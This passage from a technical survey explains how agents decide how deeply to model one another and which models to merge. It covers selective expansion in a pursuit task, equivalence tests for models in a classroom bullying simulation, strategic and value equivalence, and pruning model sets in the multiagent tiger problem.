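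2. Pass this estimate up the tree and find the action the subject agent would then choose.
3. Compute the expected gain from expanding the leaf.
4. If the highest gain exceeds a threshold K, expand that leaf, put uniform guesses beneath the new matrix, and pass the resulting prediction up to the root. Otherwise stop and take the currently favoured action.

The expected gain from leaf l is

gain(l) = P(a′, b′) − P(a, b′) − C(l),

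where a is the action the agent favours now, b′ is what it would expect the others to do if the estimate for l were right, and a′ is its best response to b′. P is the payoff in the root matrix. The time cost C(l) covers computing the matrix and passing the prediction upwards, plus an urgency term that grows without limit as a deadline approaches.

Suppose the first of the two robots choosing between sites A and B uses this search. With a uniform guess about the second robot, A is worth 2.5 and B is worth 1.5, so the first robot favours A. If the table gives a probability of 0.8 that the second robot goes to A, then A is worth 1.6 and B is worth 2.4, so the first robot would switch to B. The expected gain is 2.4 − 1.6 = 0.8, minus the time penalty. If the table instead gives a probability of 0.2, A remains the better site. The expected gain is then negative, because only the time penalty remains,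 so the robot drives to A without expanding any model.

This helps only if estimating a gain takes much less computation than expanding a leaf. It usually does, because an expansion requires a simulation for every entry of the new matrix, whereas passing a prediction up through an existing matrix usually means finding the largest of a few numbers, one for each action.

### Why a higher expected payoff is not a gain

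In the first case above, the estimate lowers the robot's expected payoff from 2.5 to 2.4. A robot that expanded models only when it hoped to find a higher payoff would not expand this one, and would drive to A expecting 2.5 when the estimate implies that A is worth only 1.6. As Vidal and Durfee point out, ignoring a model does not stop the other agents from taking the actions it predicts. In the second case, the expected payoff rises from 2.5 to 3.4, but the robot was going to A anyway, so the estimate does not improve its decision.

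The algorithm's estimate of the gain can still be wrong, because it averages the possible strategies at a leaf before computing the gain. Suppose the second robot always went to A in half of the similar situations and always to B in the other half. The average is 0.5, so the first robot would still choose A and the estimated gain is zero. But if expanding the leaf showed that the second robot was certain to go to A, the first would switch to B and earn 3 instead of 1. This happens half the time, so the expansion is worth 1 on average, before accounting for the time it takes. Vidal and Durfee argue that similar strategies at a leaf usually lead to similar strategies at the root, and that their test results support this. The approximation is weakest when the agent is close to switching, which is also when more information is most useful.

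The search also looks only one expansion ahead. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives a fuller definition, in which the value of a computation is the improvement it brings if the agent chooses all later computations optimally, minus their total cost. The difference matters when two models change the decision only in combination. Suppose a risky action yields 4 unless two other agents both interfere, in which case it yields 0, and a safe alternative yields 1.5. With uniform guesses about both agents, the risky action is worth 3. Learning that one of them will certainly interfere lowers this only to 2, so expanding either model alone shows no gain. The agent therefore stops searching and takes the risky action, and if both agents interfere it gets 0 when it could have had 1.5.

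A slightly negative K would let the search continue in such cases, as Vidal and Durfee note, but it would also allow fruitless expansions. They set K to 0 in their tests.

### The pursuit experiment

Vidal and Durfee tested the algorithm on the pursuit task with four predators. A predator's payoff for a move was the reduction in its distance to the prey, plus 5 for each of the four quadrants around the prey that contained a predator. This rewarded the predators for spreading out, so each had to predict where the others would go. The results are averages over 20 or more runs.

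| Method | Matrices expanded | Moves until the prey was caught |
|---|---|---|
| Full tree, 1 layer | 1 | never caught |
| Full tree, 2 layers | 4 | 23.4 |
| Full tree, 3 layers | 13 | 22.4 |
| Full tree, 4 layers | 40 | 17.3 |
| Selective expansion | 4.2 | 18.5 |
| Greedy rule (approach the prey) | – | 41.97 |

The two-layer tree used almost as many matrices as selective expansion but took about five moves longer, so choosing which models to expand made a difference. The gap between 17.3 and 18.5 moves is harder to interpret because Vidal and Durfee don't report how much the runs varied.

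Whether the pruned search saves time overall depends on how long it takes to compute a matrix. Let t be the number of moves in the chase, N the number of matrices a predator expands per move, and x the time to expand one matrix as a fraction of the time to make a move. The total time is approximately

T = t(Nx + 1).

This gives 17.3 + 692x for the full four-layer tree and 18.5 + 77.7x for selective expansion. The two are equal when x = 1.2/614.3, or about 0.002. If a move takes one second, selective expansion is faster whenever a matrix takes more than about 2 milliseconds. It is faster than the two- and three-layer trees however long a matrix takes. The greedy rule, which needs no matrices, becomes the fastest method once a matrix takes about 0.3 times as long as a move.

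The 0.002 figure is very sensitive to noise. If the pruned search had needed 19.5 moves instead of 18.5, the break-even point would be 0.0036, and with 17.5 moves it would be 0.0003. The formula also leaves out the time spent estimating gains and assumes the prey waits while the predators think.

Building the table of estimates takes even more computation. Vidal and Durfee built it beforehand by generating random situations and running the full method on them to three or four layers. To keep the table small, they recorded only the quadrant for anything more than two squares away, which reduced about 4 × 10¹¹ possible situations to around 3,000. Most entries held about five earlier results. At 13 or 40 matrices per result, filling the table took roughly 200,000 to 600,000 matrices. Selective expansion saves about 2,500 matrices per chase across the four predators, so it would take some 80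 to 240 chases to save as many matrices as the table required.

The table also contains a good deal of knowledge about the task. Vidal and Durfee did not test a predator that acted on the table's predictions without expanding anything, so it is unclear how much the search added. They warn that more complex tasks would need a much better way to recognise similar situations, particularly where agents' behaviour depends on their beliefs as well as their positions.

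They do not prove a bound on the loss. A bad estimate can make the agent overlook a model that would reverse its decision, and because the threshold K limits only the gain the agent expects to miss, the actual missed gain can exceed K.

### When modelling others pays at all

The pursuit algorithm assumes that some modelling is worthwhile. *Learning Nested Agent Models in an Information Economy* (Vidal and Durfee, 1998) examines when it is, using a simplified version of the University of Michigan Digital Library, where programs buy and sell services such as web searches. A buyer asks for bids, sees the sellers' prices, picks a seller and pays. It finds out the quality of what it bought only after paying.

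Agents at depth 0 did not model others and learned by trial and error which prices worked best for them. At depth 1, a buyer remembered the quality each seller had delivered, and a seller remembered its rivals' past bids and the prices buyers had accepted. Sellers at depth 2 assumed that everyone else reasoned at depth 1. Each market had five buyers and eight sellers. Every seller delivered a fixed quality, at a cost equal to that quality, and buyers valued a purchase at three times its quality minus its price. Vidal and Durfee ran each market 100 times for 10,000 auctions.

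When all agents were at depth 0 and all sellers offered the same quality, the price settled. A single seller that moved to depth 1 gained nothing, because there was nothing left to predict. When qualities differed, prices fluctuated and a seller gained from moving to depth 1. That seller's share of sales rose linearly with volatility, the fraction of auctions at which the price changed. Vidal and Durfee's explanation is that an agent that watches others learns faster than one that learns only from its own rewards, and that speed matters more in a changing market.

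Volatility is easy to measure, so an agent that has not yet built any models could use it to decide whether to start. But the slope of the line depended on the mix of agents and the distribution of prices, and a seller would have to know both. The volatility that matters is also the market's volatility after the seller has started modelling, though this distinction made little difference in markets with more than about five other sellers.

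Deeper modelling sometimes lowered profits. Sellers of poor goods could pass as good sellers to depth-0 buyers, and depth-1 sellers did so especially well. But depth-1 buyers remembered who had cheated them. Against these buyers, a depth-1 seller earned less than an otherwise identical depth-0 seller because it wrongly assumed they were naive and charged too much.

The advantage of depth 1 also shrank as more sellers adopted it. With more than four such sellers, a seller that stayed at depth 0 earned more than a similar one at depth 1. A lone seller at depth 2 won the overwhelming majority of sales against depth-1 sellers, even when some of them offered slightly better quality. But Vidal and Durfee gave this seller perfect models of everyone else, so the result shows the most depth 2 could achieve rather than what an agent could achieve by learning. None of the profit figures account for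 the cost of computation. Vidal and Durfee hoped to build agents that would find their own best depth as they traded, but left this for later work.

### Other measures of what reasoning is worth

Economists have applied a similar rule to people. Alaoui and Penta (2016), in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, model a player who takes another step of reasoning if its value is worth the mental effort. *Cognitive sophistication and deliberation times* describes this value as essentially the largest improvement in payoff that the step could bring. The model predicts that people reason more deeply when more is at stake, and Alaoui and Penta confirmed this in an experiment.

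This rule needs no table of past results because the value of further thought depends only on the payoffs, but it can lead to a lot of unnecessary thinking. In the two-site game, a robot that favours A could gain at most 2 by switching to B, when the other robot is certain to go to A. It would therefore think further whenever another step reduces its payoff by less than 2, however unlikely that gain is.

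Gurney and Marsella (2026), in *The Theory of Mind Utility*, propose a stopping rule based on confidence. A person tries out candidate explanations of someone's behaviour and stops adding layers when the expected rise in confidence falls below a cost threshold. They give one possible formula for confidence, 1 − Π(1 − f), where f is how well each candidate fits the behaviour. Under this formula, two candidates that each have a fit of 0.7 give a confidence of 0.91, even if they predict opposite actions. Gurney and Marsella acknowledge that high confidence means only that the behaviour makes sense, not that the chosen explanation is right. Their theory deliberately leaves action to other processes. An agent that has to act, however, can stop modelling too soon under this rule, or keep modelling to gain certainty that doesn't change its decision.

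*Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) models an observer searching for something that another agent may know how to find. At each step, the observer compares how long it expects the search to take if it acts now with how long it expects the search to take if it watches for a while first. For each hypothesis about the other agent's goal and beliefs, it predicts where that agent would go and how much seeing that path would narrow the search. Watching is worthwhile only if it saves more time on the observer's own route than it takes.

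Under a deadline, the value of further reasoning also depends on how fast the situation is getting worse. Noh and Gmytrasiewicz, in *Towards Flexible Multi-Agent Decision-Making Under Time Pressure*, computed in advance how decision quality improves with the amount of information considered. Their agents then combined these results with an estimate of urgency to decide how much information to consider. A second method, which used rules prepared in advance to shorten the list of actions to consider, added less overhead but could not adapt to changes in urgency. Both methods saved computing time and performed well in a simulated air-defence task.

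Some recent designs decide only once how deeply agents should model one another. *Agents That Model Agents* (2026), a proposal for control programs in 6G mobile networks, defines the best depth as a balance between strategic advantage and the computation required. It then fixes the recursion at two levels for every situation, on the grounds that deeper predictions cannot be checked against network measurements.

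### Choosing whom to model

In a crowd, an agent can save more computing time by leaving out whole agents than by trimming layers. Qiu, Ouano and colleagues (2025), in *A Player Selection Network for Scalable Game-Theoretic Prediction and Planning*, trained a neural network to choose which agents a robot can leave out as it moves among others. Their planner computes an equilibrium for the paths of all the agents in the game. Its computing time grows with the cube of the number of agents, so a game of three takes about 1/37 as long as a game of ten.

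At each step, the network takes everyone's recent movements as input and gives each agent a weight between 0 and 1. The planner considers only agents with weights above 0.5. During training, the network was penalized for the robot's travel and collisions, and for the number of agents it kept. It thus learned roughly which agents were worth the computing time needed to model them, much as the pursuit table did, but without a separate search at every move.

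In simulations with ten agents, the network reduced the game to 2.75 players on average. The smallest distance between the robot and another agent averaged 0.50 metres, compared with 0.57 metres when the planner included everyone. A simple rule that kept only agents within 1.5 metres averaged 0.48 metres with fewer players than the network. Standard errors were as large as 0.04 metres, so it is unclear whether the network did better than that rule. Qiu and colleagues do not prove a limit on how much safety can be lost.

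Leaving agents out can even improve decisions if the time saved goes into better planning. In the simulations in *Scalable Decision-Theoretic Planning in Open and Typed Multiagent Systems* (Eck, Shah and Doshi, 2020), firefighters modelled only some of their neighbours and extrapolated to the rest. When planning time was fixed, those that modelled fewer neighbours earned higher rewards because they could simulate more possible futures. The paper also proves a bound on the loss from modelling only some neighbours, whereas Vidal and Durfee's algorithm has no such bound.

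### Language models and the cost of constant prediction

For agents built on language models, predicting a partner can do harm as well as take time. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents, a robot and a simulated human, on 1,000 household tasks. The agents could not talk, but in some conditions they could see each other's actions when in the same room, or automatically shared what they knew about where objects were. In half the conditions, each agent also had to predict its partner's next action every time it chose its own. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed by the two strongest of the four models tested.

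| Information available | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite: no prediction | With prediction | DeepSeek V3.2: no prediction | With prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own observations only | 80.4 | 76.0 | 82.3 | 75.2 |
| Shared object locations | 79.9 | 75.8 | 82.2 | 75.6 |
| Partner's activity visible | 81.2 | 79.1 | 83.6 | 78.4 |
| Both | 81.1 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 80.0 |

Across all four models, prediction lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons. Szlatincsán and colleagues suspect that agents committed too early, leaving a job undone because they expected their partner to do it. Wasted effort fell in 11 of the 16, which fits this explanation because the agents seem to have deferred to each other more. Seeing the partner's activity was more useful and required no forecast. The prompts that asked for predictions also described the partner's available actions, so the extra text may account for some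 of the drop in success. The study did not test agents that could choose when to predict.

Smaller studies also found mixed effects. *Don't Make the LLM Read the Graph* (2026) gave language models diagrams of players' beliefs in the cooperative card game Hanabi. Shallow diagrams seemed to help slightly with three players, while deeper ones lowered scores by 1.5 points with five players, but each condition had only ten games. In *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a module for reasoning about others helped some older models, but adding another module for beliefs made one of them worse.

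Language models can benefit from choosing what to compute. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) added an explicit step for deciding what to work on next, which improved the results of three frontier models on four benchmarks in every matched comparison at the main budgets. The method is general and does not specifically address reasoning about partners.

In two designs, agents model their partners only when something seems to have changed. In a card game described in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), an agent stops modelling its partner once the partner's behaviour appears to have settled. If the behaviour has not settled, the collaboration suffers and the agent may not notice.

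*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that uses a statistical estimate that takes little compute and reserves the language model for when that estimate fails. The agent assigns a probability to each task its partner might be carrying out, and updates these probabilities after every action it sees. Before each update, it checks how likely the partner's recent actions were under its previous best guess. If the likelihood is below a threshold, and the guess had been stable and confident, the agent interrupts what it is doing and asks the language model for a new plan. A waiting period keeps it from replanning too often.

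In two layouts of a cooperative cooking game, agents that used simpler replanning triggers, such as a regular interval, could earn similar rewards. But they replanned more than 100 times per episode, roughly a hundred times as often as this agent. This agent was also less likely to continue a task that did not fit with what it knew its partner was doing.

Surprise triggers replanning regardless of the expected gain, so the agent wastes effort when a partner's unexpected move leaves the agent's own best action unchanged. The agent also judges the partner's actions by how it would do the same task itself, so a partner that works in an unusual way can seem to have changed its mind.

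## Merging models that make no difference to the decision

Selective expansion limits how deeply an agent models others. A subject agent that holds many alternative models of another agent can often also save work by merging those that call for the same action.

Pynadath and Marsella's *Minimal Mental Models* (2007) proposes three tests for deciding when two models can be merged. With each test, the program compares every candidate model with the models it has already kept. It discards the candidate if it passes the test against any of them, and otherwise keeps it.

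### Three tests for merging

Let π(m) be the policy that model m predicts for the other agent, and let r(m) be the policy the subject agent would choose if it believed m. U(r, π) is the subject agent's expected payoff when it follows r and the other agent follows π. The loss from mistaking a true model m for m′ is then

loss(m, m′) = U(r(m), π(m)) − U(r(m′), π(m)).

The program applies one of these tests to a candidate m and a kept model m′:

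1. Behavioural equivalence: solve both models and discard m if they predict the same policy.
2. Utility equivalence: solve both models, find the subject agent's response to each, and discard m if the loss is zero or less.
3. Approximate utility equivalence: do the same, but discard m if the loss is at most a threshold θ.

The loss can be negative because the other agent may itself be wrong about the subject agent, and a mistaken response can then happen to work better. In *Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games*, Nguyen, Seo and Wang (2026) use the same quantity, which they call regret, to measure the quality of an opponent model.

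In the two-site game, the first robot prefers site A when p, the probability that the second robot goes there, is below 2/3. Models with p = 0.2 and p = 0.6 predict different behaviour, so the first test keeps both. The second test merges them because A is the better site either way. A model with p = 0.7 makes B slightly better, worth 2.1 against 1.9 for A. If the first robot mistook this model for the one with p = 0.6, it would choose A and lose 0.2 in value, so the third test merges the two models if θ is 0.3.

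With n candidates and k models in the final set, a program that stores its results solves the other agent's problem n times for the first test and compares policies at most nk times. The other two tests also require solving the subject agent's own problem n times and doing up to about nk more payoff calculations. Pynadath and Marsella suggest approximate shortcuts to reduce the work, either comparing a model only with its nearest neighbours or checking a random sample of models or of policy entries.

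Models that pass the first test usually pass the second too. The exception is when the subject agent cares about the other agent's state of mind as well as its actions. For example, a teacher may prefer being liked to being feared even if the pupils behave equally well in both cases. The teacher could then merge the two models of the pupils under the first test but not under the second.

### A bully's models of the teacher

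Pynadath and Marsella tried the tests in a simulated classroom with a bully, a victim, an onlooker and a teacher. The bully is the subject agent and decides whether to pick on the victim. The onlooker then laughs or does nothing. The teacher can respond by doing nothing, or by scolding or punishing the bully, the onlooker or the whole class, which gives her seven options.

The bully wants to gain power, win the onlooker's approval, and reduce the victim's power. He loses power when the teacher punishes him. The weights he puts on his three aims define his type. The teacher wants to increase the power of each of the three students, and puts a weight on each of these aims too. If the weights add up to 1 and vary in steps of 0.1, there are 66 types of bully and 66 candidate models of the teacher.

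A policy for the teacher specifies one of seven responses to each of the four combinations of what the bully and the onlooker might do, so she has 7⁴ = 2,401 policies. To solve one candidate model, the program tried every policy, worked out how the two students would respond to it, and picked the best one for the teacher. The bully knew the onlooker's true preferences and assumed that the teacher knew the bully's.

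Each type of bully applied each test to all 66 candidates. The table, compiled from Pynadath and Marsella's results, shows how many bully types ended up with sets of each size.

| Test | 1 model | 2 models | 3 models | 4 models | 5 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 58 |
| No loss | 0 | 11 | 8 | 47 | 0 |
| Loss of up to 10% | 7 | 45 | 13 | 1 | 0 |
| Loss of up to 25% | 16 | 44 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
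| Loss of up to 50% | 29 | 35 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss of up to 100% | 52 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first test accounts for most of the reduction. Across all 4,356 pairings of a bully with a teacher, the teacher chose only 8 of her 2,401 policies. Most of the others make no sense for her. For example, no bully prefers being punished, so she would never punish him for behaving well and let him off for picking on the victim.

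The second test removes distinctions that don't matter to a particular bully. A bully who cares only about hurting the victim can merge models that differ only in whether the teacher punishes the bully. He still needs to know whether she punishes the onlooker, because the onlooker's laughter hurts the victim too.

How many models a bully can drop by accepting some loss depends heavily on his type. Seven types can treat all teachers alike and lose at most 10 per cent of their expected payoff. Another type still needs four models at a tolerance of 25 per cent, and could lose up to half his payoff by dropping even one of them. For 14 types, a single model is not enough even at a tolerance of 100 per cent, because acting on the wrong one would leave them with a negative payoff. A designer therefore needs to look at the subject agent's payoffs before choosing a suitable number of models.

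Smaller sets of models make the bully's own problem far easier. His policy assigns one of two actions to each model of the teacher, so there are 2⁶⁶ policies (about 7 × 10¹⁹) with 66 models but only 16 with four. However, before merging any models, the program had to evaluate 66 × 2,401 = 158,466 teacher policies for each type of bully. This computation is worthwhile if the bully reuses the reduced set for many decisions. Pynadath and Marsella did not test how well bullies with reduced sets performed while still learning which teacher they faced.

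### When merging can still cause a loss

Pynadath and Marsella's guarantee applies only to the candidates on the list. A real teacher's weights could fall between two points on the grid, and narrowing the gaps with steps of 0.01 would increase the number of candidates from 66 to 5,151. A recent experiment by Nguyen and colleagues shows what can happen when the list does not cover the other agent. They tested several ways of modelling an opponent in simplified poker and a negotiation game. Their method based on a library of strategies came very close to the best possible payoff against opponents that played a mixture of those strategies, but against other opponents the library-based methods did no better than a uniform guess.

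The guarantee also depends on the subject agent's current payoffs. Suppose the value of being alone at site A falls from 4 to 2. The first robot should now go to B whenever p is above 0.5, so it should act differently under the models with p = 0.2 and p = 0.6. If it has kept only the model with p = 0.2, it will go to A in both cases and lose 0.4 when p is actually 0.6. Models merged for one task may therefore be of little use in another. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) makes a similar criticism of methods that adapt to individual partners without learning models they can reuse in different tasks.

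Uncertainty between models causes a more serious problem, because the second and third tests compare models as if the subject agent would be sure of one or the other. Suppose the robot merges p = 0.6 into p = 0.2, which passes the test with no loss, and also keeps a model with p = 1. If it gives the two remaining models equal weight, the average is 0.6 and it goes to A. But if the discarded model was the right one to combine with p = 1, the average should be 0.8, and the robot loses 0.8 by not going to B. Merging behaviourally equivalent models avoids this problem because they contribute the same prediction to any average.

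Learning can go wrong for the same reason. Two teachers may be utility equivalent for a bully even though only one of them punishes the onlooker. If the bully has kept only the model of the other teacher and then sees the onlooker punished, he may wrongly shift his belief to some third kind of teacher.

The order of the candidates can also affect which models the program keeps. With θ = 0.3 and the order 0.2, 0.6, 0.7, it keeps only the first. In the reverse order it keeps both 0.7 and 0.6, because mistaking 0.6 for 0.7 loses 0.4, which is more than θ. Ties can also leave an unnecessary model in the set produced by the second test, which Pynadath and Marsella describe as minimal. A model with p = 2/3 makes both sites equally good. If the robot breaks the tie in favour of B and considers this model first, it will also keep the model with p = 0.2, which would have been enough on its own.

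Approximate equivalence is not transitive. Mistaking p = 0.9 for 0.7 causes no loss, and mistaking 0.7 for 0.6 causes a loss of 0.2, but mistaking 0.9 for 0.6 causes a loss of 1.4. A program that merged models through such chains could incur a loss far above the threshold. Pynadath and Marsella's procedure avoids this by comparing every candidate directly with a kept model, so the order of comparison affects how many models remain but not the maximum loss from any single mistake.

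### Strategically relevant information

In *Who Needs to Know?*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2023) determine what an agent must know about its partner's policy to respond optimally. They call two partner policies strategically equivalent if the agent has exactly the same set of best responses to both. Information is strategically relevant if it helps to tell which class of equivalent policies the partner's policy belongs to, and irrelevant if it only distinguishes policies within a class. A driver, for example, needs to know which side of the road other people drive on but not where they are going.

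Lauffer and colleagues prove that these classes are the largest groups of policies for which knowing the group is enough to determine the best responses. The two-site game has three classes: p below 2/3, p exactly 2/3 and p above 2/3. The first robot needs to know only which class the second robot's policy belongs to.

In a game with many steps, listing every policy would take far too long, so their algorithm works backwards from the last step. It relies on a theorem in the style of Bellman's equation, which expresses the value of a decision in terms of the values of the decisions that can follow it. According to the theorem, two partner policies are equivalent after a given history if they meet two conditions:

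- The subject agent has the same best actions against both, and those actions have the same value.
- The policies remain equivalent after any of those actions and any observation that could follow.

The values have to match because the value of a later position affects which earlier action is best. At each step, the algorithm combines every action the partner could take now with the classes it has already found for the next step. It calculates the value of each of the subject agent's actions, then groups combinations that have the same best actions and value. One policy can represent each later class. For example, if the game can move to either of two states and the partner's later policies fall into three classes in each, the algorithm has to consider only nine continuations, even if each class contains thousands of policies.

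Lauffer and colleagues applied this to a signalling game and to several tasks in the cooking game Overcooked. The Overcooked tasks with full visibility lasted 7 to 11 steps.

| Task | Classes | What an agent needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Add an onion exactly one step after a tomato | 2 | who fetches which vegetable |
| The same task, with the pot blocking the view of the partner | 6 | who fetches which vegetable, and which of three times to use |
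| Share a kitchen with one useful central tile | 2 | who takes the tile first |
| Work in a cramped kitchen | 2 | who collects onions first |
| Carry ingredients around a central island | 1 | nothing |
| Identify a symbol from a one-bit signal | 3 | what the signal means, or that the receiver ignores it |

Blocking the view triples the number of classes in the first task because the cooks can no longer see and adjust to each other's timing. In the kitchen with the island, the cooks could use different pots or walk round in different directions, but each can see what the other does and respond. Lauffer and colleagues argue that programs trained without any human data cooperate fairly well with people in Overcooked partly because the game rarely requires both players to choose between incompatible plans at the same moment.

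In the tasks with the island, the central tile and the cramped kitchen, the agent needs to know that its partner is playing an equilibrium, but not which one. The analysis of these tasks covers only partners whose policies form part of an equilibrium, and a partner that simply stood in the corridor would call for a different response.

The computation is practical only for small problems. In the first task, an older method for finding best responses exceeded a 30-minute limit when planning more than two steps ahead. The new algorithm planned further ahead, but Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge that complex tasks will need approximations.

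### How the two guarantees compare

Two strategically equivalent policies are always utility equivalent, since any best response to one is also a best response to the other. The reverse isn't always true, because utility equivalence requires only that one chosen response works for both. Unlike utility equivalence, strategic equivalence is transitive, so the program finds the same classes whatever order it examines the policies in.

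This stricter relation can produce far more classes. Lauffer and colleagues give the example of two players who each earn 1 if they choose the same option and 0 otherwise. If the partner picks at random from some subset of the options, the best responses are exactly the options in that subset, so every subset defines its own class, and ten options give 1,023 classes. Under utility equivalence, ten models are enough, one for each option, because a player can choose any option in the partner's subset without loss.

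Lauffer and colleagues compute the classes for partners that play best responses or equilibria, so their guarantee does not depend on a grid of candidates. But the guarantee has no threshold for small losses, and they leave approximate best responses for later work. Their method also has the same problem when the agent is uncertain about its partner. The policies p = 0.2 and p = 0.6 are strategically equivalent, but they can lead to different decisions, as in the example of the robot that also considers p = 1. Knowing the class is enough only once the agent has narrowed the possibilities down to one class.

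### Comparing expected payoffs

Conroy, Zeng and colleagues (2016) proposed a different criterion for merging models in *A Value Equivalence Approach for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams*. These diagrams are a graphical counterpart of I-POMDPs. Two models are value equivalent if the subject agent expects the same payoff from its optimal policy whichever of them it includes in its set of models of the other agent. In a five-step version of the tiger game, merging by value equivalence removed more than half of the models that behavioural equivalence would keep.

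Models with the same expected payoff can lead to different decisions. In the two-site game, the first robot expects 3 from going to A if p = 1/3, and 3 from going to B if p = 1. If these are the only two candidate models, they are value equivalent. But if the first robot keeps only the p = 1/3 model, it will go to A, and if the second robot always goes there too, the first gets 1 instead of 3. Conroy and colleagues prove that replacing a model with one whose value is within ε changes the expected payoff by at most ε. This bound applies to the payoff the agent predicts with the reduced set, so it doesn't limit how much the agent could lose if the discarded model is the correct one.

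The planner also faces a practical obstacle, which Conroy and colleagues call a paradox. It has to solve the full problem to find out which models it could have left out. They avoided this by estimating the payoffs from records of past play. In their first test, a drone had to intercept another drone on a 5 × 5 grid and started with 20 models of it. With enough data, it earned about as much over five steps as a planner using behavioural equivalence, and sometimes more. That planner could not handle seven steps, whereas the new method reached ten. But the records came from drones that followed policies already computed using exact or approximate behavioural equivalence, so the savings do not account for the computation needed to solve the problem the first time.

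The second test used fights between groups of three units in the strategy game StarCraft, for which records of human play already existed. Value equivalence reduced the set of models by about 20 to 30 per cent. This was enough to plan seven steps ahead, where behavioural equivalence ran out of memory. The most lenient threshold, 0.3, made the results erratic.

### Which differences between partners matter in practice

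Recent systems group partners by how well they work with one another's teammates. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained many pairs of agents separately and then swapped their members. They measured the similarity of pairs A and B as

s(A, B) = (J(A, B) + J(B, A)) / (J(A, A) + J(B, B)),

where J(A, B) is the score when the first member of pair A plays with the second member of pair B. A value close to 1 means that swapping partners costs little, which makes this a rough form of approximate utility equivalence. Because the formula adds the two swaps together, a large loss in one can go unnoticed if the other goes well.

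The program trains one policy for each group of similar partners. When it meets a new partner, it only has to infer the partner's group. In a signalling game where each pair had developed its own code, this method did about as well as a single policy trained with all the partners when there were few of them, and better when there were many. It also did better in Overcooked. Ni and colleagues do not prove a limit on how much is lost when a partner is put in the wrong group.

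Such losses can be large. *ROTATE* (2025) reports that test teammates scored much higher on average with a policy trained for them than with one trained for another teammate. The gap is partly due to the choice of teammates, because the researchers had trained some of them to do badly with other agents' partners.

People also seem to find some facts about a partner much more useful than others. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025) reports interviews with people who had worked with a software agent in a simulated search task. Twenty-three participants valued knowing how the agent planned its path and chose targets, because they could then anticipate its moves. Thirteen mentioned its strengths and weaknesses, such as its ability to avoid damage from weapons, which helped them divide the work. Most found the exact formulas behind its priorities too complex to use during the game.

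An agent can learn to track useful facts about its partner without an explicit partner model. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks with memory to play Overcooked with partners that differed in how fast they could prepare ingredients and serve soup. The only training signal was the task reward. When the agent could decide which job its partner did, simple classifiers could predict the partner's speed at each job from the agent's memory. The classifiers did much worse when the agent had no control over its partner's job.

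This fits the idea that agents track what affects their decisions, but the evidence is mixed. An agent trained with just one partner had no reason to learn how partners differ, yet the classifiers recovered more about partners' speeds from its memory than from the memory of the agent without control. Some of what the classifiers found may therefore be information the agents picked up but did not use.

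## Keeping the set of models small over time

Merging equivalent models before the first step shortens the subject agent's list of candidate models, but the list grows again once the agents start to act. Each model of the other agent contains a belief about the world, which changes with every action that agent takes and every observation it makes. The subject agent cannot see what the other agent observes, so it has to allow for every possible observation, and one model becomes several.

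Suppose the subject agent starts with |M| models, and the other agent has |A| actions and |Ω| possible observations. After t steps there can be as many as

|M|(|A||Ω|)^t

models. The factor |A| allows for ties between actions. If every model has a single best action, each step multiplies the number of models by |Ω| at most.

The standard example is the multiagent tiger problem, which has two doors, one hiding a prize worth 10 and the other a tiger that carries a penalty of 100. An agent hears a growl from one of two sides, and either a creak from one side or no creak. With six possible observations, one model can become six after a single step. A list of 100 models could grow to about a billion by the tenth step. Even if the other agent hears only growls, the list could reach 51,200 by then.

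I-POMDP Lite avoids this growth by assuming that the other agent sees everything, so there are no beliefs to track. Without that assumption, the subject agent can still track far fewer models, because they predict fewer different behaviours as the end approaches. If b is the other agent's probability that the tiger is on the left, then opening the left door at the last step is worth 10(1 − b) − 100b = 10 − 110b to that agent. This is better than listening, which is worth −1, if b is below 0.1. By symmetry, the agent opens the right door if b is above 0.9, and otherwise it listens. The models therefore predict only three different behaviours at the last step, however many models there are.

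### Updating only the models that lead to new behaviour

A planner could create all the updated models, solve them and then discard the duplicates, but it would need enough memory to hold the full set first. *Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams*, by Yifeng Zeng and Prashant Doshi, describes a way to avoid creating the duplicates:

1. Solve every initial model for the whole length of the plan. Each solution is a policy tree, which gives a first action, a second action for each possible observation, and so on.
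2. Merge the trees, starting from the last step. Wherever two subtrees prescribe the same behaviour, keep one copy. The result is a policy graph, whose nodes are actions and whose edges are observations.
3. For each model and each observation, follow the matching edge in the graph. If no earlier update has reached the node at its end, create the updated model.
4. If an earlier update has already reached that node, create nothing, and add the probability of the skipped model to the equivalent one.

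Suppose three steps remain in the tiger problem, the other agent hears only growls, and the subject agent has three models of it, with b = 0.01, 0.05 and 0.5. In all three models, the other agent listens first. It could then hear a growl from either side, so each model has two possible updates, making six in total.

The first model's belief becomes about 0.05 after a growl from the left and 0.002 after a growl from the right. In the first case the other agent listens again, and opens the left door only if the next growl comes from the right. In the second case it opens the left door at once. Both behaviours are new, so the program creates a model for each. The second model leads to the same two behaviours, although its beliefs are different, so the program creates nothing. The third model's belief becomes 0.15 after a growl from the right, and the agent again listens and perhaps opens the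 left door. A growl from the left raises the belief to 0.85, which leads to a new behaviour, so the program creates one more model, for a total of three from six possible updates.

Moving the probabilities of skipped updates affects the subject agent's predictions. Suppose the three original models are equally likely and the tiger is on the left, so each growl comes from the left with probability 0.85. The three new models should then have probabilities 0.62, 0.10 and 0.28. If the program instead dropped the skipped updates and rescaled the rest, the probabilities would be 0.46, 0.08 and 0.46, and the subject agent would greatly overestimate how likely the other agent was to open the right door.

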